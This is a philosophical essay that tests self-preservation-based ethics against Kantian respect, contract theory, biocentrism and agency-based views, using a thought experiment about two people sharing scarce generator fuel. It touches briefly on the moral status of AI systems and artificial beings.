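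On another approach, whether the agent uses the stranger merely as a means depends on how she reasons. She does if she would go ahead whether or not he consented. If she nurses him while he works, but would force him to work if he refused, then on this view she is merely using him, even though he is willing and she is kind.

None of these accounts applies easily to the cable, because an agent who unplugs the stranger isn't obviously using him. She wants his fuel and would be just as pleased if his bed were empty. To condemn her, a Kantian needs the other half of the formula, which requires her to treat him as an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* reports that some Kantians consider this half far more important. Kant explained this requirement by contrasting price with dignity. Something of equal value can replace a thing that has a price, but a person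 has dignity, so nothing the agent gains could be a fair exchange for the stranger's life.

### Staying alive as a duty

In the *Groundwork*, Kant also wrote that people have a duty to preserve their lives, but he did not base this or any other duty on the desire to survive. Nearly everyone takes anxious care of themselves because they want to live, and Kant thought this care usually has no moral worth. He did see moral worth in a man who has lost all wish to live but stays alive because he ought to.

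Kant based this duty on the same formula that protects strangers. He argued that someone who kills himself to escape misery uses a person merely as a means to keep his condition tolerable until the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is difficult to see how people who break such duties treat themselves merely as means. A patient who asks to die because another month would bring only pain doesn't seem to be using herself as a means to anything.

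Even if Kant was wrong about suicide, his view has an advantage over Hobbes's. For Kant, staying alive is one duty among others, so it need not come first. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he imagined a prince who threatens to execute a man unless he gives false evidence against an honest person. The man may not know whether he would refuse, but Kant thought he would admit that he could, because he knows that he ought to. Hobbes gave a condemned man no reason to spare an innocent guard who stood between him and escape. Kant can say that both men would wrong someone by saving themselves.

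### The authority to make demands

The agent can respect the stranger without admiring him. In "Two Kinds of Respect" (1977), Stephen Darwall distinguished appraisal respect from recognition respect. Appraisal respect is esteem for a person's character or skill, so people deserve different amounts of it. Recognition respect means giving something its proper place in deciding what to do. A lazy and dishonest stranger still has a claim to stay plugged in, even though he has lost his claim to esteem.

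Recognition respect in this broad sense isn't necessarily moral. A sailor respects the sea by taking its dangers into account, and an agent who takes the resource view respects a well-armed neighbour in the same way. Moral respect requires her to treat his being a person as itself a limit on what she may do.

In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Darwall tried to explain where this restriction comes from. Suppose a man on a bus is standing on your foot. You could tell him that your pain is bad, which gives him a reason to move and the other passengers a reason to push him off. Or you could demand that he move because it is your foot. The demand gives him a different reason, which depends on your authority to make it and on his being answerable to you. He would owe it to you to move even if moving made somebody else's foot hurt just as much.

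Darwall holds that free and rational agents all have this authority over one another. Treating someone well doesn't require recognizing that authority. A kind slaveholder may give a slave everything he asks for without accepting that the slave has any right to demand it. If the agent shares the fuel only because sharing suits her, the stranger is in a similar position, since she can change her mind without owing him an explanation.

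An unconscious man can't demand anything. Darwall suggests that other people can make demands on his behalf, as trustees do. But a trustee can only press a claim that the person already has. If the man's claim rests on what he will be able to demand when he wakes up, then someone who will never wake up has no such claim for a trustee to press.

### If cruelty were always fatal to the cruel

If a disease killed every cruel person within a year, an agent who cared only about surviving would have a conclusive reason never to torment anyone, including a stranger whom nobody would miss. On cruelty, an ethics based on self-preservation would then have authority, the right content and the right scope. But the disease wouldn't be the reason cruelty is wrong, because a cure wouldn't make it permissible to torment people.

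H. A. Prichard pressed this kind of objection against every attempt to base duty on self-interest. He argued in *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* that if we learn that keeping our promises benefits us, we will want to keep them, but we still won't be convinced that we ought to. According to Brown's *Glaucon's Challenge, Rational Egoism and Ordinary Morality* (2012), Prichard used his 1928 inaugural lecture to single out the assumption that an action must benefit the agent to be right, which he thought Plato shared with many others. *Prichard vs. Plato* denies that Plato substituted interest for duty. Even if Prichard misread Plato, his objection applies to anyone who does make that substitution.

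In *Underivative Duty*, Hurka (2010) distinguishes a stronger and a weaker form of the argument. Prichard thought that whatever explains a duty also determines what the duty is. If we ought to keep promises only because it benefits us, then our real duty is to benefit ourselves, and there is no duty to keep promises. Hurka thinks Prichard needed only the weaker claim that self-interest is the wrong explanation, even if keeping promises always benefits us. On this view, we ought to keep a promise because we made it, and we ought to relieve someone's pain because that makes her life better.

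The weaker form is hard to reject, and it counts against more than crude selfishness. Aristotle's virtuous man may let his friend perform a noble deed in his place, but on Hurka's reading he does so because giving up the deed is nobler still, so he keeps the greater share of nobility. Two such friends who see a man drowning might each insist that the other rescue him. They behave generously, but the drowning man's life isn't their ultimate reason for saving him.

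Prichard turned the objection against Kant, who also proposed testing principles by asking whether everyone could act on them. The Kant scholar Thomas Hill, whom Hurka quotes, observes that we don't adequately explain what is wrong with slavery by saying that not everyone could be a slave-owner. The formula of humanity explains the wrong better, since it refers to what the slave-owner does to the slave.

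Prichard wrote in *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* that the duty not to hurt another person's feelings requires no relation beyond our both being human beings in the same world, whereas a debt depends on something the debtor has done and a duty of gratitude depends on a favour. The two occupants of the building are related in this way before either of them has said a word. Hobbes couldn't say that the agent wronged the stranger unless she had first promised him something.

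### Could survival justify an unselfish motive?

A self-preservation theorist can answer that a person's motive may differ from what justifies it. Suppose a doctor recommends singing in a choir because it is good for the lungs. A patient who thinks about her lungs all evening will probably give up, while one who comes to love the music will keep going and benefit more. Similarly, the agent might live longest if she came to care about other people for their own sakes. Her survival would justify this concern, but she wouldn't be thinking about survival when she shared the fuel.

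Prichard himself distinguished an act's rightness from its motive. He held that people who pay their bills because they fear the county court have done what they ought, though not in the way they ought. By similar reasoning, a motive may still be good even if its justification is selfish. This is the theorist's best reply, and it answers the charge that an ethics based on survival must produce cold, calculating people.

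The undetectable betrayal remains a problem for an ethics based on self-preservation, even if the agent has come to care about keeping her word. Suppose that over the next year she will have ten chances to cheat, all of which look safe. Nine are safe, and each would raise her chance of surviving the year by one percentage point. In the other case, someone would find out, and her chance would fall by twenty points. If she can't tell them apart, cheating every time would lower her chance by eleven points, so she is better off being a person who never considers cheating. This justifies her honest motive. But tonight she knows that nobody will find out, and her honesty stops her from taking the fuel, which would raise her chance of survival by a point.

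Gauthier's constrained maximiser faces the same difficulty, since a disposition can be useful without making every act that follows from it rational. If the theorist replies that survival justifies the motive, which the agent can't switch off for one night, then the agent is like someone whose fear of heights generally keeps her safe but occasionally stops her from crossing a sturdy bridge. That person can be glad of her fear without believing that the bridge is dangerous. Similarly, the agent can be glad that she is unable to cheat the stranger, yet have no reason to think that cheating would be wrong.

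The theorist could instead justify the practice of promising. A driver must stop at a red light because it is red, although the rule exists to prevent crashes. Likewise, betrayal may be wrong because it breaks a promise, although people maintain the practice of promising because it helps them survive. Within the practice, this correctly explains why betrayal is wrong. But a driver at a red light on a road she can see is empty can know that it would be illegal to go and still wonder whether she has any reason to wait. If her own safety is the only possible reason, she has no reason to wait.

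This account also leaves out the stranger's complaint. He would complain that someone he trusted had deceived him and taken fuel he was counting on, not that she had departed from a motive or practice that usually served *her* well.

### Organisms with a good of their own

Self-preservation may be more useful to ethics as a fact about the agent who receives concern. On this approach, the reason to leave the stranger's cable alone is that *he* is trying to stay alive.

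In *Respect for Nature* (1986), the philosopher Paul Taylor applied this idea to every organism. He called each one a "teleological centre of life", a unified system whose activities tend to keep it in existence and realise its own good. An oak has a good in this sense without being aware of anything. *Nonhuman Value* (Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh, 2022) uses the term "conation" for this inclination of living things to continue, expand and enhance themselves.

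Taylor knew that this didn't yet give anyone a reason to care about oaks, so he added what he called the biocentric outlook. It holds that humans belong to the Earth's community of life on the same terms as other species, that all species depend on one another, that each organism pursues its own good in its own way, and that humans aren't naturally superior to the rest. He argued that an informed and clear-headed person would accept this outlook and then find respect for all living things the only fitting attitude.

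He argues against human superiority by pointing out that people judge it by human standards. We rank ourselves first because we can reason, but a cheetah would come first if the standard were speed. This is a fair criticism of human pride, but it doesn't show that oaks have worth. Someone who stops believing that humans are superior to oaks could just as well conclude that neither has any worth of its own.

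The philosopher Hans Jonas looked to metabolism for the missing step. Unlike a stone, an organism must constantly replace its matter to continue existing. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), he argued that this makes an organism free, because it doesn't depend on any particular matter, but also needy, because it always needs more. He thought that by keeping itself alive, it affirms its existence against the constant possibility of death. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he concluded that living things have purposes, that having purposes is good in itself, and that anyone with power over such a vulnerable being is responsible for it. His main example was a newborn baby, whose mere breathing, he thought, obliges the people around it to take care of it.

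On the resource view, a pure self-preserver can safely kill the stranger because he needs fuel and can't defend himself, but for Jonas much the same facts make whoever can reach the plug responsible for him. Since this responsibility doesn't depend on getting anything in return, Jonas could extend it to people who will live centuries from now. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, argue similarly that people who make artificial beings with moral standing may owe them special care, as parents do their children, because they made these beings vulnerable without their consent.

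The example of the newborn is persuasive, but this may be because she feels hunger and cold, and because most people who see a baby feel tenderness or pity, rather than because she metabolises. A tapeworm also metabolises and is at the mercy of the vet who treats its host, yet few people think the vet is responsible for its welfare.

### Valuing agency itself

Other writers base moral standing on agency rather than life. Delon's *Agential value* holds that all agents and all sentient beings (those that can feel, particularly pleasure and pain) have welfare and moral status. On this view, an animal, robot or AI system could matter for its own sake without feeling anything.

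Pumo, with the editor Chase Carter, goes further in two online essays. In the discussion of *On the Moral Patiency of Non-Sentient Beings (Part 1)*, they argue that agency is more fundamental to a person than experience. They imagine removing all of a woman's experience but leaving her goals and her ability to choose. The result, which they call a "blindmind", would keep pursuing her projects and might try to get her experience back. If we removed her goals and choices instead, what remained might have experiences but would no longer be her. They conclude that the agent is what matters morally, and that experience is something an agent can have.

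One commenter objected that we may want to help this blindmind only because it values experience, as we do. That would give us no reason to help a blindmind that just wants to make paperclips. The essay's defenders also argue that many people would respect a stranger's choices even if overriding them would make him happier, so they already value something besides his feelings. This is a good argument against the view that only feelings matter, but it doesn't show that choices matter in a being that has no feelings.

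In *A Framework for Agency Utilitarianism*, Pumo develops the idea into a theory, described in the introduction as extremely speculative, whose aim is to increase agency, or choice, throughout the universe. Its "Non-Tool Principle" forbids using anything as a tool if it could be something else. A tool adds to the world's agency mainly as an extension of a larger agent, as an arm does, whereas an autonomous agent can add to it by acting separately. A chess program is therefore a tool, so beating it repeatedly is not wrong. Enslaving a person would be wrong because he is not a tool, even if someone had altered his mind to make him a perfectly happy slave.

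The principle resembles Kant's, but it is based on a total that people should increase, not a limit that protects each agent. Pumo compares agents to chess pieces, whose value depends on their position, so sacrificing a queen to protect a pawn can make sense. In an emergency, the more intelligent of two agents has priority, other things being equal, but an agent loses value if others could easily copy it. The theory seems to favour unplugging the stranger if that would leave more choice in the world. Like Hendrycks's formula, it also makes sacrificing a person easier to justify when someone else could replace him.

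### Too many beings

These theories protect far more beings than Kant's does. Sebo thinks we should give at least some moral consideration to quintillions of beings, including invertebrates and some AI systems. Owe and colleagues point out that people could mass-produce artificial beings, or copy them onto new computers, until these beings greatly outnumbered humans and could outvote them.

Such numbers are a serious problem for any theory that adds up interests. Suppose a course of antibiotics kills a trillion bacteria and each counts a billionth as much as a person. Taking the antibiotics would then be as bad as killing a thousand people. A limit on what we may do to others avoids this sum, but if it ruled out killing anything alive, it would forbid people to wash their hands.

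Taylor therefore proposed rules for conflicts. People may kill organisms that endanger them, but may not destroy harmless ones for trivial purposes, such as collecting rare wildflowers. If they have an important purpose, such as building a museum, they should do as little harm as possible. When the basic interests of humans and harmless organisms conflict, each should get a fair share. But he allowed people to kill for food when they would otherwise starve, because they don't have to sacrifice themselves for other living things.

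This permission becomes a problem when there is fuel for only one occupant. If a person may kill a harmless animal of equal worth to save her own life, it is hard to see why she may not kill the stranger. Taylor could answer that human beings owe each other a distinct kind of respect as persons. That would protect the stranger because he is a person, not because he is a living thing that preserves itself.

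### Self-maintenance without feeling

Self-maintenance may not matter in something that feels nothing. *Response to Taking AI Welfare Seriously* asks what the harm is when an agent's goals fail but nobody experiences the failure. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel explain that, on a utilitarian view, we may treat oysters purely as instruments if they have no more experience than we normally suppose plants have. Suppose one occupant of the building is a machine, and engineers have somehow established that it feels nothing. It would still ration its power and plead for fuel. If it lost its memory, its owners might lose something valuable, but it is hard to see who else would be worse off.

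People's judgements about this case may be unreliable, since it is hard to imagine something pleading for its life without imagining that it minds dying. Requiring pleasure and pain for moral standing may also be too strict. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel cite the philosopher David Chalmers's example of "Spock", who has a rich conscious life and reasons very well but never feels pleasure or pain. Killing him seems wrong. But Spock is conscious, so the example doesn't support moral standing for an oak or a blindmind.

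A being can also matter without preserving itself. A very premature baby can't breathe or keep warm without machines, and a person in despair may stop eating, but neither has less moral standing because of it. Their cells still maintain themselves, but that isn't enough to give them standing, because the cells of a severed arm that doctors are keeping alive do the same, and nobody thinks the arm has standing of its own.

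### The five cases compared

The table shows what each view implies about the five cases. The entries for the enlarged-self view follow Hendrycks's formula, and those for respect follow the view that each person's standing limits what others may do to them.

| | Resource view | Contract view | Enlarged-self view | Respect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal stranger** | Spare him while attacking is too risky | Agree to share, and spare him | Little beyond the resource view | Spare him |
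| **Powerless stranger** | Unplug him | No rule protects him | Unplug him to gain five days | Spare him |
| **Undetectable betrayal** | Take the fuel | Leave it only if she has become trustworthy | Take it if he is a stranger | Leave it |
| **Partner no longer useful** | Unplug him | Keep sharing only if she has become trustworthy | Spare him if he has become close enough | Keep sharing |
| **Rescue that risks her life** | Stay upstairs | Go if she has promised and is trustworthy | Go if he is close enough | Free to go, but not obliged unless she promised |

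All four views can give the agent a reason to spare an equal, but only respect gives her one that doesn't depend on his strength, his agreement or his closeness to her. Respect alone doesn't settle how to divide fuel that neither of them owns, but its defenders could adopt Hobbes's rules of equal shares or drawing lots.

The contract view leaves the decision to her own interests, which favour killing the powerless stranger, though it doesn't require this. The enlarged-self view gives him some weight, but not enough to outweigh five days of her life. Respect theorists protect him for different reasons. Jonas would point to his helplessness, while a Kantian would say that he is still a person with ends while he sleeps.

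Spinoza would forbid the undetectable betrayal, but not because the stranger is part of the agent, so the table follows Hendrycks here.

The partner who has repaired the generator does better than the powerless stranger on two of the views. On the contract view, he made a bargain while he still had something to offer, and a constrained maximiser will keep that bargain. On the enlarged-self view, three days of working together may have given him a larger share in the agent's pattern. An agent who respects others treats the partner and the powerless stranger alike, because neither man's standing came from his work.

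The resource view implies that an agent who goes down to the cellar to rescue the stranger is making a mistake. A limit on what she may do *to* him doesn't show otherwise, since staying upstairs does nothing to him. To explain why the rescue makes sense, a respect theorist needs the positive half of Kant's formula. If the stranger is an end in himself, his life is worth saving for his own sake. But the agent is an end in herself too, so she doesn't have to risk her life unless she has promised to.

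### An agent who cares about nobody else

Defenders of respect start from ordinary moral convictions, so we should expect respect to fit those convictions best. These defenders still have to explain why an agent with no concern for others should accept it.

Darwall's answer resembles those of Gewirth and Korsgaard. Someone who demands something of a person, instead of just forcing him, assumes that he can see the demand as legitimate and freely comply with it. Darwall argues that anyone who makes demands recognises an authority that the other person shares. His argument has the same limit as theirs, because it doesn't apply to an agent who makes no demands and only uses force, such as by locking a door.

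Kant first tried to derive the moral law from freedom. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he wrote instead that our awareness of it is a "fact of reason", which we can't derive from anything more basic. In *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?*, Prichard argued that it is a mistake to demand a proof of our obligations, just as it is to demand a proof that we really know that seven times four is twenty-eight. We can only do the sum again, and someone who doubts an obligation can only put herself in the situation again or imagine it vividly. This may help a person whose interests have distracted her from what she knows. But someone who cares only about preserving herself could consider a stranger's situation as carefully as anyone and still see no reason to spare him.

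Respect theorists can reply that principles of self-interest need justification too. Hurka illustrates this with a man who wants above all to be rich, and whose best way to get rich is to kill his cousin and inherit her money. If people ought to do whatever best satisfies their desires, he ought to kill her. Most of us are more certain that he ought not to than we are of that principle, which rests on intuition as much as the duty not to kill does. The principle that everyone ought to preserve herself also rests on intuition. A person who was indifferent to her own future could ask why she should save fuel for tomorrow, and telling her that she will need it to survive wouldn't answer her question.

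This is a good reply to an egoist who claims reason is on her side. But the agent with her hand on the stranger's cable doesn't have to claim that she *ought* to survive, because wanting the fuel is enough to make her take it. If the respect theorists are right, she wrongs him, but they can't show her this by appealing to anything she already cares about.
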